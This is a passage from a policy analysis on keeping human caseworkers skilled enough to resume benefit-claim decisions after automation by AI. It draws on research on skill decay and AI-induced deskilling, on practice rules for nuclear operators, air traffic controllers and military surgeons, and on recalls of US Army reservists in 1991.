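The 2025 review leaves out purely mental skills, and deciding a claim is almost entirely mental. The main benchmark that includes such skills is still a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and others, which used 189 data points from 53 articles. As Tatel summarises it, people lost almost no skill within a day and 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. The average loss was 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which call for problem solving and decisions, and 0.75 on physical ones. Only about 2% of the data points, or roughly four, involved gaps of more than a year. The 2025 review's accuracy line gives a loss of about 1.2 standard deviations at twelve months, so the two agree fairly well, although neither has much data on gaps that long.

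The gap between mental and physical tasks suggests that casework skills may fade faster than the table shows. A smaller meta-analysis of workplace training, which Tatel also reviews, found a similar gap, with performance falling by 0.35 standard deviations on mainly cognitive tasks but rising slightly on mainly physical ones. However, some of the cognitive tasks in the 1998 data were very different from office work, such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly because the syllables have no meaning.

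Casework is also complex, which may slow the loss. Tatel found that people generally kept complex skills better than simple ones, perhaps because complex skills take more effort to learn. Accuracy on real-world tasks fell by about 0.05 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.16 on laboratory tasks. At the slower rate, after allowing for the larger initial drop that Tatel found for real-world tasks, half of an average training gain would be gone after about eight months. But the real-world tasks were also more complex, so it is unclear whether the setting or the complexity explains the slower loss. Arthur and colleagues suggest a less encouraging explanation for the better retention of complex skills, which is that complex tasks need longer tests and so give people more time to relearn during the test.

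Complexity alone does not predict skill loss well. Arthur and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a complex command-and-control simulation, in which people lost only 0.11 standard deviations after eight weeks. Solo players in the oil-rig rescue lost about two-thirds of a standard deviation after ten weeks.

Caseworkers can look up what they have forgotten, which ought to help. The students in the rescue experiment had instructions on a second screen throughout and still lost 39% of their solo score, but they were playing under time pressure. Someone with an hour for a file can make much better use of a manual, though they will decide fewer files. If managers at a claims office allow the extra time, some of the forgetting will slow decisions rather than make them wrong.

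Changes in the rules are a bigger difference between the experiments and casework, because the experiments generally test people on the same task they learned. Refreshers for caseworkers therefore have to follow two timetables. Caseworkers need to practise weighing evidence and applying rules every three to six months, even when the rules haven't changed. When rules do change, reservists need to be told as the changes take effect, and then practise applying them to real files at the next session. In a year of major reform, even a quarterly session may come too late for that practice.

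### Staff who stay in post beside the machine

Keeping some caseworkers to supervise the AI may not prevent this skill loss. Bainbridge doubted that watching a machine preserves the skill to replace it, and later writers on AI share the worry. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through long disuse because AI does the work. In principle, the employer only has to restore the practice to reverse it.

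In a classic 2014 test, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, though they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognising a failed instrument. Their performance on these tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was flying. The sample was small, and the link doesn't prove that mind-wandering caused the trouble. The pattern is still discouraging for a claims office, because its work is largely knowing where a case stands, what to do next and what looks wrong.

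The most discussed evidence on AI comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. They had about 28 years' experience on average, and the drop remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

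There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients therefore changed, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they can't rule out that the doctors were hurrying more. They also acknowledge that the largest falls came in the clinics with the best initial rates, as would happen if those clinics had just had an unusually good few months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published objections, adds that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. A real loss of skill would probably have lowered both.

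The results with the software switched on raise further doubts. In those examinations the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. In a randomised trial, the same product had raised detection by about a fifth. The simplest explanation for the low figure is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. However, a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the software's help would produce the same figure, and another trial of this class of software found no benefit.

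Even if the effect is real, disuse is unlikely to explain it, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors come to rely on the prompts and are less motivated and focused without them. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. If this explanation is right, the problem is a habit of attention, and doing nearly half of their cases unaided did not prevent it. That would cast doubt on any scheme that relies on a share of unaided cases to keep staff in practice. A habit might also be quicker to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but the study did not follow the doctors through a period without the AI.

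*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no such decline at a centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection did not fall in the rooms without AI, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept up a higher rate. This study is also observational and covers only one centre, but it lasted three years instead of six months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

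The evidence that experienced people lose their skill within months while still doing many cases unaided is therefore weak. This is little reassurance for an office where AI has decided every claim for two years, because its supervisors would be doing no cases unaided. The experiments on disuse match their situation more closely than the colonoscopy studies do.

### Learning new rules with AI

Because benefit rules change, people who supervise an AI have to learn new material as well as remember the old, and relying on the AI can impair that learning. In a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with a Python code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. After at most 35 minutes on the tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged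 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code and least on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the mistakes that the unaided programmers made and had to fix. How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well. Four participants who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and then wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. But these groups were tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the seven may have been keener to learn.

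The trial measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost an old one, and the quiz came immediately afterwards, so how long the gap would have lasted is unknown. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, which is far behind what offices use now. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that need fewer questions from the user to reduce learning further, because some of the learning came from working out what to ask. If a claims office used a system that applied a new rule to every file before any of the staff had to interpret it, they might approve hundreds of correct decisions without being able to apply the rule themselves.

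Two earlier experiments that Shen and Tamkin describe are closer to office work. In one, AI improved people's performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement did not carry over to the next tasks, which they did without AI. In the other, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not without it. Neither experiment shows that anyone lost a skill they already had, but both suggest that staff who join after automation could look competent for years without ever learning the job.

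*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. The researchers varied the cost of each request, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, while those who had put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the result doesn't clearly show that asking caused the difference, although the researchers used a statistical model to separate each person's starting ability from later change. Logic puzzles also differ from contested claims, which often lack fixed rules and a single right answer.

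### Whether supervising an AI counts as practice

Supervision counts as practice only when the supervisor decides the case before seeing the AI's decision. A caseworker who just reads the AI's summary and approves the result gets little practice at weighing evidence and reaching a decision. In the quiz in Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who had relied on AI came closest to the others at understanding finished work and fell furthest behind at finding errors in it. This suggests that a supervisor could still understand the AI's decisions after losing the ability to notice that one of them ignores a medical report.

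Staff are unlikely to keep up the harder kind of supervision through willpower alone. In the logic puzzles, people took more help when it cost less, and in an automated office the AI's answer is free and already on the screen. The software would have to hide that answer until the caseworker had recorded a decision. Claims handled this way would take about as long as claims decided without AI, so an agency could do this for only a small share of them. In the office that once had 1,000 posts, doing it for 5% of claims would occupy about 50 people full time. Giving a reserve of 1,000 ten training days a year would cost slightly less, at 45 salaries. Spreading the same hours across more staff would keep more people in practice, but each of them less thoroughly.

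The agency also needs to check whether the practice is working. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the easiest kind of skill loss to detect, because people start to fail assessments they used to pass, but this is true only if they take the assessments without AI. Wu and colleagues found that people's results with AI overestimated how well they did afterwards on their own. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI adoption have the same weakness, since they record how well people use their existing skills far more readily than whether anyone is forming new ones. An office could report excellent figures for claims approved per day even if none of its staff could still decide a claim without AI.

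A fair test would give supervisors a handful of recent claims to process under the current rules, with the AI switched off, and score the first few separately. The evidence on disuse suggests they should take it every three to six months, like the reservists. Supervisors who pass can count as current in the handback plan. Those who fail will need the same refresher as people returning from outside.

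## Minimum-practice rules and rotations in licensed work and military surgery

Testing reservists every few months shows whether they can still do the job. Regulators of some dangerous occupations also require a minimum amount of work on real cases. People who fall below the minimum can't work unsupervised until they requalify, even if they would pass a test. These rules are the best available guide to how much real work a standby caseworker might need. Most require more than the ten training days a year in the earlier cost estimate.

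### Nuclear operators and air traffic controllers

*Conditions of licenses* (10 CFR 55.53), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a licensed operator at an American nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. The rule matters most for licence holders who spend most of their time on other work, and who are the closest thing a plant has to a reserve.

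Operators who miss the minimum can return only after working 40 hours of shifts under another operator's direction, in the position they will fill. These hours must include a tour of the whole plant and all shift handover procedures. One week is enough partly because inactive operators have kept up their training. Every licence holder has to complete a requalification programme and have a medical examination every two years, and the plant must certify that a returning operator's qualifications are still valid. A former caseworker who had done no training since leaving would be much less prepared to return.

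The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American air traffic control. Its *Air Traffic Familiarization/Currency Requirements for En Route/Terminal/System Operations Facilities* requires controllers to direct traffic for at least 16 hours a month, including an hour on each position for which they hold a certificate. First-level supervisors and support specialists who stay current need eight hours, spread over at least two positions. Anyone who falls short in any month has to recertify before working a position again.

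The FAA does not count time spent instructing a trainee or checking a colleague's skills toward its practice minimums, even though the instructor is watching live traffic throughout. It evidently also doubts that supervising is as good as doing the work. It accepts simulation for only one requirement, a quarterly quota of radar-guided approaches.

In 2020 the pandemic left some controllers without enough work to meet these minimums, because their facilities had cut their hours. On 1 May the FAA's *Air Traffic Control Specialist Currency Requirement Adjustment* (2020) halved the monthly requirement and dropped the one-hour minimum for each position. The notice cites the lack of opportunity to practise and contains no evidence that half the hours would keep controllers competent. The FAA's current rules require the full hours again.

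### The same hours in a claims office

Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter come to 224 hours a year, or about 13% of a 1,760-hour working year. For a reserve of 1,000 people, that equals the work of 127 full-time posts, all of it on real cases that the agency would have to keep for people rather than give to AI.

| Standard | Hours a year | Share of a working year | Full-time posts for 1,000 reservists |
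|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operator, 12-hour shifts | 240 | 13.6% | 136 |
| Power reactor operator, 8-hour shifts | 224 | 12.7% | 127 |
| Air traffic controller | 192 | 10.9% | 109 |
| Air traffic supervisor or current support specialist | 96 | 5.5% | 55 |
| Air traffic controller, 2020 rule | 96 | 5.5% | 55 |
| Air traffic supervisor, 2020 rule | 48 | 2.7% | 27 |
| Operator of a research or other non-power reactor | 16 | 0.9% | 9 |

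A power plant pays little extra for this practice, since someone has to run the reactor on every shift and a standby operator can take a turn. An automated claims office has no such shifts, so it would be paying people to make decisions that the AI could have made for much less. Nearly all of the 127 salaries would therefore be the added cost of keeping the reserve ready. Ten training days a year would cost 45 salaries, and permanent staff would cost 300. If the agency needed 3,000 reservists, as under the harsher assumptions used earlier, practice at the power-plant standard would cost 382 salaries, and permanent staff would be cheaper.

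More practice should make reservists more productive, so the agency would need fewer of them. But 224 hours is 2.8 times as long as ten training days. Reservists who would otherwise work at 25% of normal speed would have to reach 70% for the smaller reserve to offset the standing cost of the extra practice. Those who would otherwise work at half speed would have to work faster than current staff, so their extra practice could never pay for itself.

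The supervisors' standard is much easier to meet. Eight hours a month is one working day, or 12 days a year instead of ten. If reservists spent those days on live claims, with the AI's answers hidden, they would match the minimum that the FAA sets for supervisors who occasionally direct aircraft. They would need some more time to learn rule changes and take tests.

### How much the minimums prove

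All of these thresholds are regulatory judgements. The nuclear rule requires 14 times as much practice from an operator at a power reactor as from one at a research reactor. The difference presumably reflects how complicated the plant is and how much harm a mistake could do, since operators at research reactors are unlikely to forget 14 times more slowly. On that reasoning, a claims office could set a lower minimum than a power plant, because a colleague can check a decision before it goes out and a claimant can appeal if it is wrong.

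If people who meet a practice minimum performed well, that would not show that the minimum was the reason. Nuclear operators also requalify regularly, and those who work the most shifts may be the best operators to begin with. The FAA's change in 2020 could have been a useful comparison, but controllers were also handling unusual traffic in unusual conditions, so even a clear shift in their error rate would have been hard to interpret.

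Experts can also disagree widely about how much practice a single skill requires. The US Army requires its critical care doctors to place two arterial lines (thin tubes for monitoring blood pressure) a year, while the Air Force requires ten. The Navy sets no separate number and counts the procedure toward an overall score. These figures come from *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Assign Medical Personnel to Locations* (2025), a report by the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Defense (DoD). Since these services differ this much even though they prepare doctors for the same wars, a benefits agency shouldn't expect to find an established number of disability claims that reservists must process to stay in practice.

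### Scoring a surgeon's practice

More data exists on military surgery than on the other licensed occupations because the US armed forces have tried to measure how much relevant work each surgeon does. Most active-duty surgeons spend peacetime treating service members, retirees and their families in military hospitals, but in war they would treat gunshot and blast wounds with little help nearby. *Independent Study of Force Mix Options and Service Models to Enhance Readiness* (John, Berge and colleagues, 2023) found that moderate and severe injuries made up less than 1% of inpatient cases in military hospitals. One hospital in San Antonio had 65% of the most serious injuries. Even large centres such as Walter Reed saw fewer than two severe cases a week. Trauma specialists interviewed for the study considered a heavy load of planned operations a poor substitute for treating such injuries.

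The armed forces measure this shortage with a score for knowledge, skills and abilities (KSA). The Uniformed Services University's *‘KSA’ metrics will improve military surgeons’ readiness* (2021) explains that military surgeons and the American College of Surgeons listed 487 skills that a general surgeon needs on deployment, then linked them to more than 2,000 medical procedure codes. Surgeons earn points for each operation according to its type and complexity, and their score is the total for 12 months.

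A general surgeon needs 14,000 points a year to count as ready. The totals in Schoenfeld, Ho and colleagues' *Changes in Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* (2023) work out to 146 points for each appendix removal, 67 for each groin hernia repair and 17 for each knee replacement. At those rates, a general surgeon would need about 96 appendix removals or 209 hernia repairs a year.

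The designers set that threshold at the 70th percentile of the work done by deployed surgical teams in 2011, the busiest year of the recent wars, so about 70% of those teams did less. Patients are not known to do worse when a surgeon falls below the threshold, and a surgeon who misses it is not necessarily unfit to operate.

The military standard also has less force than the nuclear rule. The Military Health System's *Combat Casualty Care KSAs* (2018) explains that scores inform commanders' decisions about whom to deploy but do not settle them. Slides from the Defense Health Agency (2026), which runs the military hospitals, list clinical activity as one of three parts of readiness, with a knowledge test and courses in procedures that surgeons seldom perform. A claims office would need the same combination, because someone can decide hundreds of ordinary claims without seeing a rare but important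 type.

### Most surgeons fall short

*Analysis of Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* (Dalton, Remick and colleagues, 2022) used insurance claims to track general surgery in the military system from 2015 to 2019. The number of operations that earn KSA points fell by 25.6% in military hospitals, from 128,377 to 95,461. The share of military general surgeons who reached the threshold fell from 16.7% (97 surgeons) to 10.1% (68 surgeons). These figures imply that the total number of surgeons rose from about 580 to about 670, so more surgeons were sharing fewer operations.

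Over the same period, civilian hospitals performed 3.2% more of these operations on patients with military insurance, and by 2019 they accounted for nearly four times as many KSA points as the military hospitals. The military was paying for operations that its own surgeons needed for practice, but other surgeons were performing them. Similarly, an agency that sends every claim to an AI leaves its own staff with no claims to practice on.

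The pandemic made the shortage worse. Schoenfeld and colleagues compared selected operations from March to September 2020 with those in the same months of the previous three years. KSA points fell by 36% in military hospitals and 15% in the private sector.

Neurosurgeons score lower still. Dewar and colleagues calculated scores for 46 active-duty neurosurgeons in 2022, and only two reached their specialty's threshold of 8,000 points (*Optimizing Military Neurosurgery Readiness*, *Military Medicine*, 2026, as described in Womack, *Two of Forty-Six*, 2026). The researchers nevertheless judged the threshold reasonable and attainable, and concluded that military hospitals did not supply enough suitable work.

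The Inspector General found similar problems among doctors in emergency medicine, critical care and anaesthesia. Of these doctors, only 9% in the Army, 25% in the Navy and 41% in the Air Force met their own service's yearly requirements. The services set different requirements, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But the Air Force also gave more of its people suitable work. It assigned 85% of its emergency doctors to military hospitals or civilian partners, compared with 27% in the Army. Even counting those on loan to hospitals, 58% of the Army's emergency medicine providers were not treating patients in either setting.

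Hospital work did not always keep wartime skills current. Of the 35 doctors and nurses whom the Inspector General's staff interviewed, 21 had trouble maintaining those skills, including some who were treating patients. One critical care doctor had personally performed ten procedures since 2018 at the largest military hospital, compared with 950 while moonlighting at a civilian hospital and during a nine-month deployment. The doctor also supervised trainees at the military hospital, but did not consider supervision or simulation a substitute for performing the procedures.

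Lack of practice also drives people out. In a 2024 survey of Navy emergency doctors cited by the Inspector General, worry about losing skills was the main reason junior officers left. Caseworkers may feel differently about benefit claims, but a reserve that gives its members no real work might lose the ones who care most about doing it well.

### Missing records and doubtful scores

Some military surgeons appear unready because the records omit their operations at other hospitals. *Case Volume and Readiness to Deploy* examined nine surgeons at one military hospital in 2021. Only three reached the readiness threshold through their work there, but seven did when the researchers included operations elsewhere. The hospital's leaders had encouraged outside work, so its surgeons were probably busier than most.

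The calculation can also go wrong. *Optimizing combat readiness for military surgeons without trauma fellowship training* (2023) calculated the score of one surgeon at an Army hospital from two sources. The records under the surgeon's national identification number gave 5,278 points, while the surgeon's own case log gave 3,297. A difference that large could easily change whether someone meets a threshold.

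It is harder still to show that the points predict good surgery. *Evidence-based Surgical Competency Outcomes from the Clinical Readiness Program* (2021) describes direct tests of military surgeons, which found significant gaps in knowledge and skills. Such tests come closer to measuring what a surgeon can do than a count of operations does. *Putting the Ready in Readiness* goes further by examining the care that 12 surgeons who had been through a readiness programme gave to 60 casualties at Kabul airport on 26 August 2021. This is the right kind of evidence, but a sample of 12 surgeons on one day is too small to show whether the threshold should be 14,000 points or half that.

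An agency building a reserve could do better at fairly low cost by giving people different amounts of practice, testing them all on the same closed files, and seeing where accuracy starts to fall.

### Rotating surgeons through civilian trauma centres

The armed forces' main remedy is to send surgeons to civilian hospitals that treat many serious injuries. In *Initial Assessment of a Regional Military-Civilian Partnership on Trauma Surgery Skills Sustainment* (Ruggero, Farnand and colleagues, 2022), three Navy surgeons took turns on call, under supervision, at a busy city trauma centre. Over 24 shifts of 24 hours each, they performed 39 operations and earned a total of 11,683 points. They averaged about 300 points per operation, twice the number earned for removing an appendix.

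The study's best-known result, that two calls a month would give a surgeon more than 80% of the yearly requirement, is a projection. The three surgeons worked 24 shifts in total, the number one surgeon would work in a year at two calls a month, so Ruggero and colleagues in effect credited all 11,683 points to one person. None of the three earned more than 5,109. The estimate is reasonable if the trauma centre stays as busy all year, but three surgeons are a small sample.

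Those 24 shifts also total 576 hours, a third of a normal working year and far more than the nuclear minimum. Surgeons on call spend much of that time waiting for patients, but a caseworker can open the next file as soon as the last one is finished and so should get much more practice from each hour.

Other studies also show that where a surgeon works matters. The Navy surgeon who had two different scores at the Army hospital worked at three hospitals over 11 months, and earned 5,954 points at the civilian trauma centre but 2,707 at the surgeon's home hospital. John and colleagues estimated that a surgeon placed full-time in a civilian trauma centre does as much work in 23 days as a military hospital surgeon does in a year. *Readiness accelerators for military general surgeons* (2026) reported that 93% of 73 surgeons in advanced training at busy civilian centres passed the military's threshold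 within six months. However, they were full-time trainees, and a reservist with another job could not match that pace.

### Steady practice or a course before deployment

According to Ruggero and colleagues, most partnerships usually provide "just-in-time" training, in which staff do a short rotation at a trauma centre before they deploy, rather than steady practice. These rotations generally last two or three weeks, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Defense Health Care* (2026). John and colleagues concluded that such rotations refresh skills but do not sustain them. They considered short rotations well suited to enlisted medical staff, whose skills are narrower and easier to refresh, but recommended full-time placements for the surgical teams that work closest to the fighting.

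This conclusion rests mainly on how much work people do and on general evidence about forgetting. A direct comparison of how well the two groups later treat casualties would be more convincing. Three intense weeks just before a deployment might leave a surgeon sharper on the first day than two shifts a month would.

But a short course works only if people know when they will be needed. A military unit usually has a deployment date, whereas a benefits agency may have to call up its reserve without warning. Even with months to prepare, the agency would have to find instructors who still know the job. Just-in-time training is therefore useful alongside regular practice, but it is a poor replacement.

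DoD policy requires the services to identify which skills medical staff can't acquire in the six weeks before a deployment, so that they can maintain those skills all year. A benefits agency could sensibly sort its work the same way. Reservists can probably relearn the screens and standard letters after a call-up, but they would need to practise weighing conflicting medical evidence throughout the year.

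### Why rotations are hard to keep going

Short-staffed hospitals are reluctant to release people for practice elsewhere. Officials at one military hospital told GAO that they had not used their partnership with a local civilian hospital for seven months because they were not fully staffed. The same would happen in government. An office that lends its former caseworkers to the benefits agency one day a month will want them back when it gets busy, and practice is easy to cancel because nobody notices the loss of skill until a call-up.

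Permission to work is another obstacle. Military doctors can practise in a military hospital in any state, but state licensing rules apply at civilian partners and can delay them. At one partnership, the first surgeons to arrive could only watch, because nobody had arranged for them to treat patients. Negotiations over malpractice insurance have held up other agreements for months. Reservists would similarly need system access and legal authority before their first practice day at a claims office, or they would spend it watching. Regular practice exposes such problems before an emergency.

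The DoD does not know how many military-civilian partnerships it has. GAO found that the Defense Health Agency had compiled lists only from time to time, and none was complete. By December 2025, an electronic repository held 3,257 agreements, including 134 that staff had labelled as intended to maintain skills, but the repository contained errors and omissions. The agency also lacked the records to judge what the partnerships achieved. Its readiness data included any clinical work from a partnership for only 53 of the 128 doctors who reported spending at least 40 hours in one over a year.

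GAO's findings show that a large organisation can run a rotation scheme for years without finding out who is practising enough. Some units checked only that people had spent the expected time at the partner hospital. The findings do not show that rotation fails to maintain skills. Record-keeping should be much easier in a claims office, because its software can log who decided each file, what kind of claim it was and whether the decision stood.

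### Somewhere that people still do the work

Rotation works for military surgeons because people still operate on patients in civilian hospitals. If machines did all the surgery there, no rotation schedule could give military surgeons practice. A benefits agency that automates completely likewise has no work for its reserve staff to practise on, so its first option is to look for an outside partner where people still do similar work.

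That partner might be an insurer, a tribunal or another public agency that still decides similar cases by hand. The military evidence suggests this could be cheap. John and colleagues estimated that moving about 700 more people into civilian trauma centres would cost $100 million to $130 million a year if the military hired civilians to replace them, or very roughly $140,000 to $190,000 each. Using reservists who already work mainly for a civilian hospital would save money instead, because the hospital would pay them for most of the year. The Navy and Air Force could save about $50 million a year by using reservists for as large a share of these surgical teams as the Army does, or about $40 million if the military also arranged partnerships to ensure the reservists got enough trauma work.

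This arrangement has two weaknesses for claims work. First, an insurer's staff practise weighing evidence but apply different rules from the agency's, whereas a wound is much the same in any hospital. The nuclear rules are stricter on this point, since an operator's licence covers only one facility. Second, the partner may also automate, perhaps with the same supplier, and the agency would then lose its source of practice at about the time it became more dependent on AI.

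### Reserving a share of claims for people

The more dependable option is to set aside some of the agency's own claims for reservists to process without the AI. If an office once had 1,000 caseworkers, giving 1,000 reservists as much practice as the power-plant rule requires would use about 13% of its claims if they worked as fast as the old caseworkers, or about 6% at half that speed. Practicing one day a month would use about 5% of claims at full speed, or a little under 3% at half speed.

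The choice of claims matters as much as the number. If managers hand over only easy files, reservists will be like a surgeon who repairs hernias all year and then has to treat a gunshot wound. The agency could adapt the KSA score by giving more points for claims that can't wait in an emergency and for those that need the most judgement. It could also copy the FAA's requirement to work every position, so that each reservist regularly gathers evidence and writes decision letters as well as deciding claims. This would keep the forms, screens and procedures for manual work in use.

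Claimants should not be worse off because reservists practise on their claims. Within each type of claim, the agency could choose files at random, so that nobody is put in the slower queue because of who they are. Once a reservist has recorded a decision, the AI could decide the same claim, and an experienced colleague could settle any disagreement before the letter goes out. This would give the reservist feedback within days and the agency a regular check on the AI's accuracy.

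Not every reservist needs to reach the full standard, because a small group of current people can help the rest return to work. Suppose 600 reservists report for work, 50 of them are current, and the agency follows the nuclear rule for returning operators. Each of the 50 supervises one colleague for a 40-hour week, and everyone who completes the week can supervise someone else. The number of people fit to work alone doubles each week, so all 600 are ready after four weeks. With only five current people, it takes seven weeks. With none, the agency has nobody to supervise the first returners.

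If 60% of reservists report when called, the reserve must keep about 83 people in practice to have 50 current ones available. At the power-plant standard, those 83 need as many live claims as about 11 full-time posts would handle. Giving the other 917 reservists ten training days each costs about 42 more salaries, so the whole reserve costs about 52 salaries, compared with 127 if everyone met the full standard. The four-week estimate is optimistic, because people who have only just returned may not be good supervisors, and one week may be too little for someone who has been away for years. A mixed reserve still looks like much better value than giving everyone the same amount of practice.

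Managers will be under constant pressure to give the reserved claims to the AI as well, because each one costs more for a person to decide, and the temptation will be strongest when a backlog builds up. The FAA cut its practice hours when there was too little work, and military hospitals that were short of people kept their staff instead of sending them on rotations. An agency that wants the practice to survive should set the minimum in a rule, require someone outside the claims office to approve any reduction, and treat reservists who miss their hours as no longer current.

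## Studies of military reservists called back to duty

Practice rules are meant to keep people fit to return, but only a call-up shows how many come and what they can still do. The best-documented example is from January 1991, during the Gulf War, when the US Army ordered about 20,000 members of the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) back to duty from civilian jobs and colleges. Army psychologists tested thousands of them on arrival, and two years later retrained a smaller group that included people who had been away for more than ten years. These studies are the closest evidence on how a recall of former caseworkers might go.

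### What each tier costs and owes

*United States Army Reserve in Operation Desert Storm* (Brinkerhoff, Silva and Seitz, 1992) describes how the Army used its different kinds of reservist. Besides the drilling units and the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR), the Army had Individual Mobilization Augmentees, each assigned in advance to a post in a full-time unit or headquarters.

| Tier | Between call-ups | Pay while waiting | Power to recall in 1990 |
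|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling units | One weekend a month and two weeks a year | About 62 days' basic pay a year | President could call up to 200,000 people for up to 180 days |
| Individual Mobilization Augmentees | Usually two weeks a year in the assigned post | Pay for training days | Same power as for drilling units |
| IRR | No regular training | None, except during voluntary training | In a declared national emergency, up to 1,000,000 reservists of all kinds for up to 24 months |
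| Retirees | Nothing | Military pension | Individual recall orders, mostly to volunteers |

A drilling reservist earns about 17% of the basic pay of a full-time soldier of the same rank, who is paid for 360 days a year because military pay counts every month as 30 days. On those terms, a reserve of 1,000 caseworkers would cost about 172 full-time salaries a year, compared with 45 if each were paid only for ten days of training. The Army's Individual Ready Reserve costs far less. GAO's *Individual Ready Reserve* (1990) reported that the Army spent about $54 million on training for this reserve in the 1988 fiscal year, or $184 for each of its 293,000 members.

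Pay comparisons leave out allowances, pensions, equipment and the people who run the reserve. In 1990 the Army Reserve had 13,703 full-time members to support its part-timers. The IRR also looks cheap because the Army has already paid for most members' years of full-time service. A benefits agency has likewise already paid for its former caseworkers' experience, but would have to train outsiders from scratch. GAO recommended deciding the mix of full-time and reserve forces by uniform criteria that cover capability, training, recruiting and availability as well as cost.

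### Who came when the Army called

The Army's personnel centre received the call-up order on 20 January 1991, sent out most of the notices the next day, and gave people until 31 January to report. Of the 20,920 people it called, 17,310 reported, a show rate of 83%. The Army had planned for 70%, a figure from a 1975 Pentagon study of earlier call-ups. Brinkerhoff and colleagues consider the study's analysis superficial, and think the figure gained credibility mainly because it had been around so long. GAO's *Personnel Problems May Hamper Army's Individual Ready Reserve in Wartime* (1983) had also found no scientific basis for the expected show rates, although the Department of Defense had directed the Army to raise its rate to 90%.

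Very few people simply refused. The Army withdrew 2,185 orders because the recipients were already in another form of military service, and excluding those orders, the show rate would have been 92%. It exempted another 706 people, more than half of them for hardship. It could not at first account for 719 people, but most turned out to have a good reason, and it classed only 80 as absent without leave. Of those 80, it later cleared 57, caught and discharged 12, and was still looking for 11 in mid-1992.

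An agency should still be cautious about planning for 83%. The Army called mainly people who had left within the previous year, and it had excluded members whose addresses were missing. In November 1982 it had no address for 28,800 of about 227,500 IRR members, or nearly 13%. If an agency had lost touch with that share of its list and 83% of the rest came, about 72% of the full list would come. In the earlier example of 300 urgent posts, with reservists working at half speed, the agency would then need 833 names, compared with 725 at 83%.

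Regular training does not guarantee reliable contact details either. GAO's *Problems In Alerting And Preparing Army Reservists For Mobilization* estimated that the Army might fail to reach about 22% of early-mobilising Guard and Reserve members promptly because their telephone numbers and addresses were wrong or missing. GAO's *Army's Ability To Mobilize and Use Retirees as Planned Is Doubtful* (1982) reported that the Army had also assigned about 90,000 retirees to report within seven days of a full mobilisation. The Army later used 1,379 retirees in the Gulf War.

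Legal compulsion probably explains much of the high show rate. By March 1991 only 6,357 IRR members had volunteered, fewer than 3% of the pool. Comparing that percentage with the show rate exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the Army never asked most members to volunteer and turned many volunteers down. But nearly everyone who reported in the January call-up had been ordered to. Terry, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation Desert Storm*, surveyed 2,641 recalled infantrymen and found that about 60% had negative feelings about the recall. About half were in college and three-quarters had civilian jobs.

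Compelling reservists to return also requires a political decision. The President authorised a limited call-up of drilling reservists in August 1990, but did not authorise the recall of the IRR until 18 January 1991, more than five months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A civilian reserve with similar legal powers could also lose weeks if ministers hesitated to declare an emergency. The IRR recall power is still used on a small scale. According to Honest MOS, an unofficial website for veterans, a July 2023 order allowed the recall of up to 450 IRR members.

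Being called up for the Gulf War did not drive many reservists away. Kirby and Naftel (1998), in *Did Desert Storm Affect Reserve Component Retention?*, followed more than 3,200 enlisted reservists for three years after the war. Of those who had mobilised, 55% stayed, compared with 60% of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Lost income had no clear effect on whether people stayed, but their satisfaction with reserve duty and their spouses' attitudes did.

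Kirby and Naftel warned that these results might not hold for frequent, unpopular call-ups, because the Gulf War had wide public support and a clear end. An agency that recalled the same caseworkers every time its AI had a fault would test their patience more than the 1991 call-up tested that of reservists.

### What recalled soldiers still knew

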